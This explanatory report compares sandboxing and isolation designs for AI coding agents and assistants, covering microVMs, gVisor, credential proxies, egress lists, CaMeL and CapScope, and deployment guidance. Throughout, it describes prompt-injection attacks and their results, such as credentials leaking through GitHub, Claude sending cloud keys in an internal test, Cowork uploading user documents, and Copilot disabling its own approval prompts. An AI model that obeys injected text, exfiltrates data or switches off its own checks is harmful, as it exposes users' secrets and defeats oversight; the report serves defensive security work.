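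At DeepSeek, half of all microVMs last longer than 15.5 minutes. Starting one in 125 milliseconds takes about 0.01% of that time, so start-up time is seldom a good reason to avoid using a microVM for a whole session. Memory is a bigger concern at that scale. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single server. The microVM count is lower partly because a microVM can store the same file data twice, once in the guest and once on the host. A developer running one agent on a laptop can mostly ignore the difference in memory use.

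Running a microVM inside a rented virtual machine, as many cloud customers would, slows it somewhat. In a small test by Oracle, Firecracker on a physical server was about 3% faster at calculation, 8–11% faster at moving data in memory and 16% faster at writing to disk in sequence than Firecracker inside a virtual machine.

Inconvenience may discourage individual developers from using microVM sandboxes more than slow speed does. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five of these sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests that measured what a user could do in them, not how secure they were. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own product, passed 19 tests each, and the other three passed 12 each.

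### A separate physical machine

The developer could also run the agent on a second computer:

program → second computer's kernel → second computer's disk

The private key stays on the laptop, and the request does not use the laptop's kernel or disk. A hostile program that completely took over the second computer would still have to attack the laptop across the network, or use an account or password that the developer had given the agent.

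A second computer also protects against hardware side channels, in which a program works out secret data from how shared hardware behaves. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that any code on a machine might exploit them, including code in a sandbox or a virtual machine. Vendors issue updates against known side channels, but a program on a different computer doesn't share the processor.

### Comparing the arrangements

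The start-up times below come from different tests and don't all measure the same thing. Firecracker's time looks shorter than Docker's partly because the measurement stops when the guest's first program launches, while Docker's covers a complete small command. Wang and Zheng also list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and 200 for gVisor, but they benchmarked only Docker and their own sandbox. In the 2019 tests by Young and colleagues, creating and removing a gVisor container took about 10% longer than doing the same with an ordinary container.

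| Arrangement | Shared with the host | What a kernel flaw could expose | Start-up time | Overhead | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | Everything the account can reach | The rest of the machine | None | None | Agents on their owner's machine with default settings |
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel and permitted folders | The whole host | About 5–30 ms | Very low | Frequent short commands on a developer's machine |
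| Container | The kernel and mounted folders | The whole host | About 0.3 s with Docker | Low | Software projects and tests, often many on one server |
| gVisor | A small set of kernel functions and mounted folders | The host, but usually only if the attacker also breaks the Sentry | Slightly longer than a container | None for calculation, very high for some file work | Untrusted code in existing container systems |
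| Firecracker microVM | Hardware, KVM and the monitor | Only the guest if the flaw is in the guest kernel, but the host if it is in KVM | Under 125 ms to the first program | Under 5 MiB, plus the guest's own memory | Code from different customers on one server |
| Separate machine | Only network connections and any shared accounts | The second machine | None if it stays on | The cost of another computer | Work that must stay away from valuable data |

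### Is a virtual machine always safer than gVisor?

Anthropic rates both virtual machines and gVisor "excellent (with correct setup)" and cautions against assuming that the one lower in the table is safer. It points out that a virtual machine's security depends heavily on the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines, such as KVM) and on the code that simulates devices.

gVisor's developers make a similar argument. Code that simulates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call, and a flaw in it can be just as serious. They also note that virtual machine monitors frequently run without a sandbox of their own, though Firecracker has its jailer. In 2018 a flaw in how software handled certain processor events affected the Xen hypervisor as well as ordinary operating systems, and developers repaired both with updates.

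Huici takes the opposite view, that only virtual machines really isolate. His main evidence is the amount of code that must be trustworthy, which he puts at about 250,000 lines for a virtual machine and 40 million for a container. Less code generally means fewer flaws, so this is a fair argument for preferring virtual machines to containers.

However, it doesn't settle the comparison with gVisor, which Huici leaves out. His 40 million lines are the whole Linux source tree, including drivers for hardware that a given server doesn't have. His figure for virtual machines counts the hypervisor but not the monitor, and a monitor such as QEMU would add more than a million lines. He also points out that "microVM" refers to the small size of the monitor, not the strength of the isolation.

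gVisor's developers and Huici each have a product to defend. Anthropic recommends both methods, and its more cautious position seems right. Either one protects the host much better than a shared kernel does, and the difference between them probably depends more on the particular setup than on the type of technology.

Setup can matter more than the boundary itself. Firecracker's documentation says that safe use by several customers "depends on a well configured Linux host operating system". If the developer shares the whole home folder with a microVM, the program inside can read the private key without escaping the microVM. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a project folder can expose passwords and access keys, because developers often keep them in configuration files there.

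Software around the sandbox can also undo its protection. Semantic Kernel had a tool that could copy a hostile program from its sandbox to the host, and Gemini CLI ran an outsider's code before its sandbox started. A stronger boundary around either sandbox would not have helped. A container with only the project files inside can therefore protect the key better than a virtual machine with careless settings.

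### When does a separate kernel matter most?

In the published attacks on coding agents, the hostile program generally used whatever access the agent already had, so it didn't need a kernel flaw. Any of the sandboxes above would have kept such a program away from the developer's private key if the operator had left the key outside the sandbox. Moving from no isolation to any well-configured sandbox therefore provides much of the benefit.

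A separate kernel protects even against an attacker who has a working exploit for the host kernel. How much that protection matters depends on what else is on the host.

The stronger isolation of a virtual machine matters most when different customers' workloads share a server, because one escape from a container could expose all of them. For this reason, the first version of AWS Lambda, a service for running customers' code, used containers to separate each customer's functions from each other but put different customers in different virtual machines.

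Stronger isolation also matters when the host holds valuable data. A developer's laptop may have only one user, but it can contain private keys, client files and a browser logged in to a bank. Those are good reasons to use gVisor or a virtual machine for an agent that runs strangers' code on the laptop.

A separate kernel adds much less protection when everything valuable is already inside the sandbox. gVisor's developers give the example of a trusted database, where an attacker who gets in has the data and doesn't need to break out. The same applies to an agent on a rented server that holds only one project. Escaping to that host would gain the attacker little, so a container would protect the owner almost as well as a separate kernel.

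## What stays exposed inside a strong sandbox, and what reduces it?

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent in a virtual machine that no program can escape. The agent needs the project's files, a key for a cloud service, a connection to GitHub and access to the developer's email. An outsider who influences the agent can misuse all of these even though nothing escapes the virtual machine. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that a sandbox does not stop an agent from abusing tools and credentials it legitimately holds.

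### Files

A program in the sandbox can read every file the developer puts there and change any that aren't read-only, so putting fewer files inside reduces the exposure. Anthropic recommends mounting only the folders the agent needs, and making them read-only if the agent just has to analyse the code.

Copying only the source files into the sandbox keeps out the passwords and keys that project folders often contain. Some tests may then fail because a settings file is missing, and the developer has to decide whether the agent needs it. A test password that gives access to nothing valuable can often replace the real one.

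### Credentials

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without having it. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that adds the right key to each of the agent's requests and forwards it to the service. The service's answer then comes back to the agent.

If a proxy had held the keys, HiddenLayer's researchers would have found none to take from the OpenClaw machine. An outsider could have used the keys only through the agent's environment, and only while it was running.

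But during that time, the outsider can do anything the keys and the proxy allow. The proxy can't check whether the operator wanted a particular database deleted. McKerchar also warns that the agent still writes the request, including its destination, so a carelessly built proxy might send the key to an outsider's server. The proxy should send each key only to the service it belongs to.

For the most sensitive services, McKerchar recommends what he calls sealed tools. The agent chooses from a few fixed operations, such as listing firewall rules, and fills in the details. A separate program holds the key and writes the request. The agent can't do anything else with the service, which makes it safer but less able to improvise. McKerchar found no single project that provides the whole arrangement.

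Encryption makes proxies harder to set up, because a proxy can't add a credential to a request it can't decrypt. The operator either installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so the proxy can decrypt the agent's traffic, or gives the agent a tool that makes the request from outside the sandbox.

### Permitted destinations

Egress control limits where stolen data can go. In Anthropic's example of a hardened container, programs can reach other machines only through a proxy on the host, which checks each destination against a list.

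The main weakness of a list of permitted domains is that the agent can send data to any destination on it, as Anthropic's guide warns. A coding agent may need GitHub to download code, but GitHub also lets people post text that others can read. In the Comment and Control attacks, the credentials left through GitHub. A flaw in Claude Code that followed CVE-2026-54316 also let data out through a permitted domain.

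An agent that can only read from the web can still leak data, because a request for a page can itself carry information. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that an agent can pass on stolen data by loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

A hostile program may also be able to reach a site that isn't on the list, because Anthropic's sandbox-runtime checks the name of the site a program requests but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic by default. A proxy that decrypts traffic gives a stronger guarantee.

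Operators can shorten the list of permitted sites and allow particular addresses instead of whole sites. A short list suits an agent that fixes bugs in one project, but it would make an agent that researches the open web nearly useless. McKerchar also suggests watching for large uploads and for text that looks like a key, which would catch a clumsy theft but probably not a few words hidden in an ordinary request.

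### Accounts

The developer's agent can answer email because the mail service accepts its login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states more generally that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take.

Narrow permissions limit the possible misuse. An assistant that drafts replies needs to read mail and save drafts, but not to send anything. Expiring permissions limit the time available for misuse, since a token that lasts ten minutes is useless to a thief the next day. McKerchar describes a system that combines the two, in which the harness requests the owner's approval on a separate device and the resulting token works only for that transaction.

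Expiring access would not have prevented EchoLeak, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked information during a search its user had just requested. Narrower access would have helped somewhat, because Copilot could not have leaked documents it couldn't read.

### Outputs that others trust

The agent's work eventually leaves the sandbox. The developer may run the new code on a laptop or ship it to customers, and an outsider who influenced that code then doesn't need to escape the sandbox. Some outputs take effect sooner. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series from Pillar Security (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), found that in four coding products, programs outside the sandbox trusted what the agent could write or reach.

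The developer can review the agent's changes before anything else uses them. Anthropic describes a file system that stores the changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged. The developer inspects the layer, then applies or discards it. The review may come too late if other programs on the host open the changed files first.

McKerchar recommends a similar review for changes to the agent's own tools and permissions. The agent may propose a new tool, but a person has to approve it before it becomes available.

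Reviewing outputs has some of the weaknesses of approval prompts, and a long code change is harder to judge than a single command. But the developer reviews the change once per task instead of answering prompts dozens of times per session, so they may give it more attention.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Limiting every exposure separately is a lot of work, and some combinations are much more dangerous than others. Willison calls one the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to collect the data and send it out. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

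The trifecta covers only theft, and an agent that deletes files or publishes bad software can do harm without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
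- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies, which gives it all three properties. The owner could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real private data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before it is sent. Most people who want help with their email would probably choose to check drafts, and their protection would then depend on how carefully they kept reading them.

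Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available, but he soon objected that it permits an agent to read untrustworthy text and change things if it has no sensitive access. Such an agent may still do harm. Cline's issue sorter came close to fitting this description, since it held no publishing tokens but could tamper with saved build files that the release job relied on.

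Memory is another difficulty, because the rule applies to one session at a time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents read a hostile email in one session, stored a false memory from it, and acted on that memory in a later session. Clearing the model's input between sessions therefore doesn't separate them if the operator keeps the model's notes.

Neither Willison nor Meta measured how well these rules work. Meta illustrates its rule with hypothetical agents and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves a warning without reading it. But both rules are useful as quick checks because an operator can apply them without testing a model.

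### Separating the planner from the reader

Both rules assume that outside text may take over the whole agent. Other designs try to prevent the takeover. They follow a principle that Willison quotes from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with serious consequences.

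Willison proposed one such design, the dual-model pattern, in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, does that reading. If the user wants a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes the summary and the software stores it under a label. The privileged model can then have the software display the text under that label without reading it.

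An injection in the email can therefore spoil the summary but cannot call a tool. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified a gap in this pattern. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes could lead it to return a different one. The privileged model would then follow its plan exactly but send the document to the wrong person.

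DeepMind's answer was CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). It keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan and uses tags to track where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags also record who may read the value. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

### An email task in CaMeL

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) works through an example in which a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

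1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address. It has not seen the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and records that it may contain untrusted text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has to answer in the form of an email address, so it cannot return a paragraph of instructions.
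4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy, which permits email only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

An injection in the email can't add a step that searches the inbox or deletes a file, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email. It can't change the reminder's wording either, since that came from the user's request. It can change the address, but the policy blocks an unfamiliar address unless the user approves it.

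Unlike an ordinary approval prompt, CaMeL's interpreter could show the user that this address came from the email. The protection still depends on the policy, though. A hostile email could replace Bob's address with another trusted contact's, and this simple policy would let the reminder through. That would hardly matter for a reminder, but for a confidential document the operator would also need a rule about who may read it.

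DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that writing and maintaining these rules is a burden. They also expect users who face too many questions to start approving everything.

### How much security, and at what cost?

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised ones, using five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. An average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, while 0.2% succeeded when every agent ran it.

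All the remaining successful attacks worked because one agent included outside text in its instructions to another, and the second agent treated those instructions as a trusted request. Agents that were each secure could therefore form an insecure system. When Peters-Gill and colleagues added a separate channel for data, outside text could no longer become part of an instruction, and no attack succeeded.

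On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The extra channel lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point.

These strong models also had the least to gain from CaMeL on the attack benchmark. Without it, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. Preventing so few attacks may not seem worth losing 13 points of task completion. But Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL's control over the plan doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so new wording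 should help an attacker much less.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results measure only the benefit and cost of fixing the plan in advance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it with and without policies on 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. They also tested Randori, an agent they built themselves:

| Design | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
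|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

In the CaMeL attack runs that finished, fixing the plan stopped all but five of 622 attacks, and turning on the policies stopped the rest. The policies also nearly halved the number of tasks completed, though the exact size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. The attacks were a fixed set, whereas an attacker who knew the design would aim at whatever the plan leaves open. In about a third of the combinations of task and attack, the steps already in the plan could have been enough for the attack to succeed. Nearly all of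 those attacks failed even without policies, but fixing the plan did not guarantee that they would.

Randori did better on tasks because, before reading anything from outside, its planning model can allow a sensitive step to use a particular outside value. If the user asks the agent to find a friend's bank details on a website and send $50, the payment has to use untrusted text from that website. CaMeL's strict policies forbid this, while Randori can permit it for that one value. This exception gives the website's owner some influence over the payment, and too many such exceptions would undo the protection.

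*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences that filter text or change the prompt, partly because the model has to write a whole program, while an ordinary agent only has to choose a tool.

### When the next step depends on the text

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the failed tasks failed because CaMeL commits to a plan before it sees any data. Sometimes the need for another step becomes clear only afterwards. An ordinary agent would add the step, but CaMeL can follow only paths already in the plan.

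The plan can include some choices. For example, the interpreter could send the reminder only if the email doesn't cancel the meeting, so the email's content would affect only which of two planned outcomes occurs. This works less well for fixing a bug, where each error message may lead to a different file and nobody can list all the possibilities beforehand.

Some users ask for what CaMeL is supposed to prevent. One of the banking tasks was to read a file and follow its instructions. With policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave the file's author control over the tools again. A task to pay whatever a file specifies has a similar problem, and it accounted for both successful attacks on Randori. Because the user has let the file determine the payment, tracking where the payment details came from can prevent the attack only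 by refusing the task.

Other defences share this limit. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the defences it reviewed could not support tasks that depend on what the agent reads. It also compared how much computation 41 defences needed, and found that 33 required extra.

CaMeL also trusts the user's first request completely. If a user pastes a stranger's message into that request, the message gets the user's authority. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust as one of three gaps in the design, along with manipulated outputs and side channels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can lose a value's restrictions in some programs. Developers can fix such flaws, but an operator shouldn't treat the current research code as a complete guarantee.

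### Why coding agents are harder to protect

CaMeL suits tools with narrow purposes, such as sending an email or making a payment. A command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a plan to "run a command" restricts very little.

*INFUSE* also tested a simplified version of CaMeL's checks on command-line agents. This version set its rules from the user's request alone, then applied them to each command. Attacks succeeded about as often as without it. Progent, another system that checks tool calls against rules, didn't measurably reduce attacks either, and it cut task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models with results. Both systems were tested only in versions adapted for the command line, and the full systems may behave differently.

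Other researchers have also found CaMeL hard to apply in new settings. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one benchmark because a generic test setup could not represent its interpreter and policies. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the dual-model pattern to computer-use agents but did not attempt to add security policies. It relied instead on redundancy and on limits to how the planner could call the quarantined model.

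### Separate permissions for each agent

Bouras and colleagues designed CapScope for coding agents. It lets an agent read outside text and change its plan, but sets limits in advance on what the agent can do. A model first sees the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. The harness turns this prediction into a set of permissions that later text can't expand.

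CapScope then divides these permissions among several agents. One can run the tests but not edit the source code, while another can edit the code. If the test output contains a fake build message with an instruction to change the code, the agent that reads it does not have permission to make the change.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with injections in documentation, instruction files, skill files (reusable instructions for agents), code comments and test output:

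| Limits on the agents | Injected action ran, of 75 runs | Repairs completed, of 75 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions achieved almost nothing because the injected instructions were for ordinary project work. Permissions suited to the task helped somewhat, but all the agents shared one set, so the agent that read the hostile test output could also edit the code. Most of the improvement came from dividing the permissions among the agents. They completed no fewer repairs than with the shared set, though the average run took more than twice as long as with no limits.

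CapScope didn't make the model harder to fool. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked it in nearly all of those 34. Agents spent some of the extra time retrying actions that the harness had refused. A person watching could have stopped those attempts sooner.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file. More generally, an injection can succeed if the permissions are wider than the job requires, or if it gets the main agent to give a helper a permission that the task as a whole allows. Permissions can also be too narrow. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out a permission the repair needed.

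The result is promising but comes from one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and five simple bugs. A large redesign would be harder to predict from file names. CapScope can't control what happens inside a permitted command. If the project's tests run hostile code, only a sandbox limits what that code can reach. CapScope also doesn't keep data secret, because an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy information between them.

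### Are these designs in use?

According to McKerchar, no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern as of spring 2026. His examples are Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI.

Microsoft has since gone furthest towards a product. On 20 May 2026, it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, now includes a system called FIDES. FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels carry over as content passes through tools. Microsoft has also described prototypes of this kind of tracking for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent.

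Developers who build their own agents can therefore use part of the approach today, but people who install a coding agent mostly can't. The CaMeL tests published in October and November 2026 still used research code, CapScope is a research prototype built on an open-source toolkit, and no major coding agent appears to have made either design its default. For now, those users must rely mainly on keeping files and keys out of the sandbox, restricting its network connections and accounts, and checking what comes out.

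## How strong should isolation be for a given deployment?

An operator can choose the barrier, the network rules and the credentials together by asking five questions:

1. Who can write what the agent reads?
2. What can the agent reach?
3. Who else shares the machine?
4. Is a person present while the agent works?
5. Can the operator undo the damage?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort because an early answer can make a later question unimportant. For example, if an agent can't reach anything valuable, it hardly matters whether anyone is watching it.

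### How each answer changes the choice

Light restrictions are enough if only the operator writes what the agent reads, because they only need to guard against accidents. If strangers can write some of it, the operator needs a barrier that holds against a program built to get past it.

Isolation should also account for text that the operator pastes in. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had supplied the prompt, it reached the model as the operator's request, and defences that look for instructions in tool outputs could not detect it.

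An agent's reach includes keys, accounts and permitted websites as well as files. Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandbox products for the security company Pillar in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* They conclude that a microVM containing cloud credentials is not meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials. This is true for the cloud account, but the microVM still protects the host better.

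Anthropic's assistant for office work, Cowork, ran in a virtual machine. A file with hidden instructions led Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account without escaping the virtual machine. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because the product needs to contact Anthropic to work. Anthropic now advises treating access to a site as permission to do everything the site offers.

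If other people's data is on the same host, the operator should use a separate kernel. Cohen and Fogel suggest asking whether a failure would expose one customer's data or everyone's. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) also recommends a new sandbox for each session, since a shared one can carry contamination between users.

A person who is present can approve unusual actions, but only if they understand them. Anthropic expects Claude Code's users to be able to read a shell command but doesn't expect this of Cowork's users, so it gave Cowork's users a fixed boundary instead of relying on approval prompts. When nobody is present, the harness should refuse anything outside the agent's permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to make sure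 they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access.

The last question determines where to require approval. An operator can restore deleted code from a backup but can't recall an email, and replacing a stolen key doesn't recover what the thief has already copied. Approval is therefore most useful before actions like sending, paying and publishing. Operators can also rule out some damage beforehand. Cowork, for instance, has a folder setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them.

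### What official and vendor guidance recommends

Three sets of published advice cover many of the same topics. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, comes from the red team at the chip maker NVIDIA, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic publishes a deployment guide for Claude Code and its agent-building kit.

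The official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It therefore represents all five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

| | NVIDIA's red team | Anthropic | Five Eyes agencies |
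|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Required: block all but known-good destinations | Allow only the sites the agent needs | Have a person approve costly actions, including outgoing connections |
| Changes to files | Required: block changes outside the project folder and to any agent configuration file | Give access only to needed folders, read-only where possible | Give the minimum access for the task |
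| Separate kernel | Recommended, preferably with a virtual machine | Often worthwhile for many customers or untrusted content | Isolate agents, with no technology specified |
| Credentials | Recommended: supply only what the task needs | Keep them outside the agent's environment | Use credentials that expire when the job ends |
| Evidence | The team's experience | Incidents and usage data from its own products | Invented scenarios |

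All three assume that the model will sometimes fail, and they limit what the agent can reach. They emphasise these limits more than having the strongest possible barrier. Even NVIDIA's team, which favours virtual machines, doesn't make them mandatory.

NVIDIA's required controls match the documented attacks well. Blocking unknown destinations would have cut off the remote command line in the 0DIN case. Protecting configuration files would have stopped Copilot from turning off its own approval prompts, and blocking changes outside the project folder would have stopped Semantic Kernel from putting a program in the Windows startup folder. But these three controls might not have protected the credentials in Comment and Control, which left through GitHub. Keeping unneeded secrets away from any agent that reads strangers' text should also be required.

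Anthropic considers operating-system restrictions a big improvement for many single developers, but recommends stronger isolation where customers share a system or the agent processes untrusted content. A developer could easily miss that the stronger recommendation also applies to a laptop agent that reads public repositories, because their content is untrusted.

Sources disagree most sharply over which tasks to give an agent. The Five Eyes agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and consider simpler alternatives first. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, because the productivity gains justify the risk if containment limits the damage.

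Anthropic sells agents, and the agencies advise governments and operators of critical infrastructure, so neither position is surprising. The agencies' rule seems the better default for an organisation that couldn't absorb a serious mistake. However, isolation can make a task less risky. Repairing an important program is fairly low-risk if the agent works on a copy, has no keys and can't release the result.

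The guidance also differs on approvals. NVIDIA's team wants a fresh decision each time an agent tries to cross a boundary, because attackers can exploit an earlier approval that the harness has saved. It also wants some actions to stay blocked even if the user approves them. The Five Eyes agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

None of this advice comes with a controlled comparison of deployments that followed it and deployments that didn't. Anthropic has the best evidence because it describes its own failures in some detail, but those failures come from one company's products. The agencies' scenarios show how harm could happen, but not how often it does.

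### Four deployments

Working through the five questions gives quite different answers for different agents:

| Deployment | Boundary | Network | Credentials | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline agent on the operator's own code | Operating-system restrictions or a container | None | None | Review before release |
| Laptop agent that reads public repositories and websites | A microVM or gVisor for each project | A short list of sites | A short-lived token for one repository | Each new site, and all changes before they leave the sandbox |
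| Pipeline agent that sorts public issues | A new virtual machine for each run | The model provider and the issue tracker | Read access to one public repository | None, since the agent can only choose a label |
| Personal assistant with email and a command line | A virtual machine or separate computer for the command line | No general web access for the command line | Permission to read selected mail and save drafts | Every message before it goes out |

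**The offline agent** runs a model on the operator's own machine and works on code the operator wrote. The only outside text it reads comes from the libraries that code uses, and the operator already runs those libraries. Nobody else uses the machine, the operator is present, and a backup can restore the project. The backup should be outside the folders the agent can change, because a mistaken command could delete the project's saved history along with its files. If the agent used a hosted model, it would need one network connection, which the operator should restrict to traffic with the model.

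**The laptop agent** reads text that almost anyone could have written, on a machine full of private data, so the whole agent belongs inside the isolation boundary. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and the servers that supply extra tools still run directly on the host. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had consented. In the most direct case, a downloaded project's settings could start a command before the user had decided whether to trust the folder. Running the whole agent in a virtual machine would have confined that command.

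*Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement in which each project has at least one virtual machine of its own. The agent has full administrative rights inside the virtual machine and can install any software there. The accepted risk is that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine gets that project's code, data and credentials, but other projects and the host's credentials stay out of reach.

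A coding agent limited to a short list of websites can't do open-ended research. The developer could have a second agent do the research in an environment with open network access but no private files, then pass its notes to the coding agent. The notes might still contain an injection, but the coding agent would have few places to send anything.

**The pipeline agent** reads text from anyone with a GitHub account, and nobody approves its actions, so it should have almost no power that an attacker could misuse. Sorting issues doesn't require access to a command line or to saved files from other jobs, which were the weaknesses in Cline's workflow.

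GitHub now offers a system along these lines, called Agentic Workflows. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agents run in short-lived sandboxes with read-only access and can make changes only through restricted outputs, such as a comment or a pull request. The principles in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) include keeping secrets away from agents and checking everything the agents write.

A maintainer can still undo this protection by giving the agent too much read access. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The attacker used a public issue to steer an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments, so private text could leak through an output the maintainer had permitted. An agent that can read only one public repository has no private code to reveal. If its only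 possible action is to choose labels from a fixed list, the most an attacker can cause is a wrong label, which a maintainer can correct.

**The personal assistant** is the hardest to secure. Anyone who knows the owner's address can write to it, and it may check the inbox while the owner is asleep. A virtual machine doesn't protect the mailbox. Even read-only access is powerful, because many services send password-reset links there. The owner could forward selected mail to a separate address and connect the assistant only to that.

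The assistant should also be split into two agents. One reads mail and writes drafts, and the other has the command line and never sees the mail. The owner passes work between them. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a stranger's email from leading straight to a command. During scheduled checks, the mail agent should only read and draft. An owner who wants a single agent to do everything without supervision is accepting a serious risk that no sandbox will remove. Under the Five Eyes agencies' rule, an organisation with sensitive mail would not deploy such an assistant at all.

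### A microVM with credentials or a container without them?

Suppose an operator can have either a microVM with broad credentials and open network access, or a container with neither. The microVM is the stronger barrier, but the container gives an attacker much less to use. A simple formula compares them:

expected yearly harm = q × (c × C + e × H)

Here q is the chance that an outsider gets a program running in the sandbox during the year. The program misuses the credentials with probability c, causing a loss of C, and escapes to the host with probability e, causing a loss of H. Damage to the project itself is the same in both arrangements, so the formula omits it.

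The following numbers are invented. Let q = 2%, c = 60%, C = $50,000 and H = $200,000. Let the chance of escape be 2% for the container and 0.1% for the microVM.

- The microVM's expected harm is 2% × ($30,000 + $200), or $604 a year.
- The container holds no credentials, so its expected harm is 2% × $4,000, or $80 a year.

The container does better because the attacker must escape it to cause any further harm, whereas the microVM already contains the credentials. The result can reverse if the attacker has a working exploit for the host's kernel, which raises the chance of escaping the container to 40% but doesn't help against the microVM. It can also reverse if the host is a shared server with many customers' data and an escape costs $5 million.

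| Situation | MicroVM with credentials and open network | Container with neither | MicroVM with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private laptop, updated kernel | $604 | $80 | $4 |
| Private laptop, attacker has a kernel exploit | $604 | $1,600 | $4 |
| Shared server | $700 | $2,000 | $100 |

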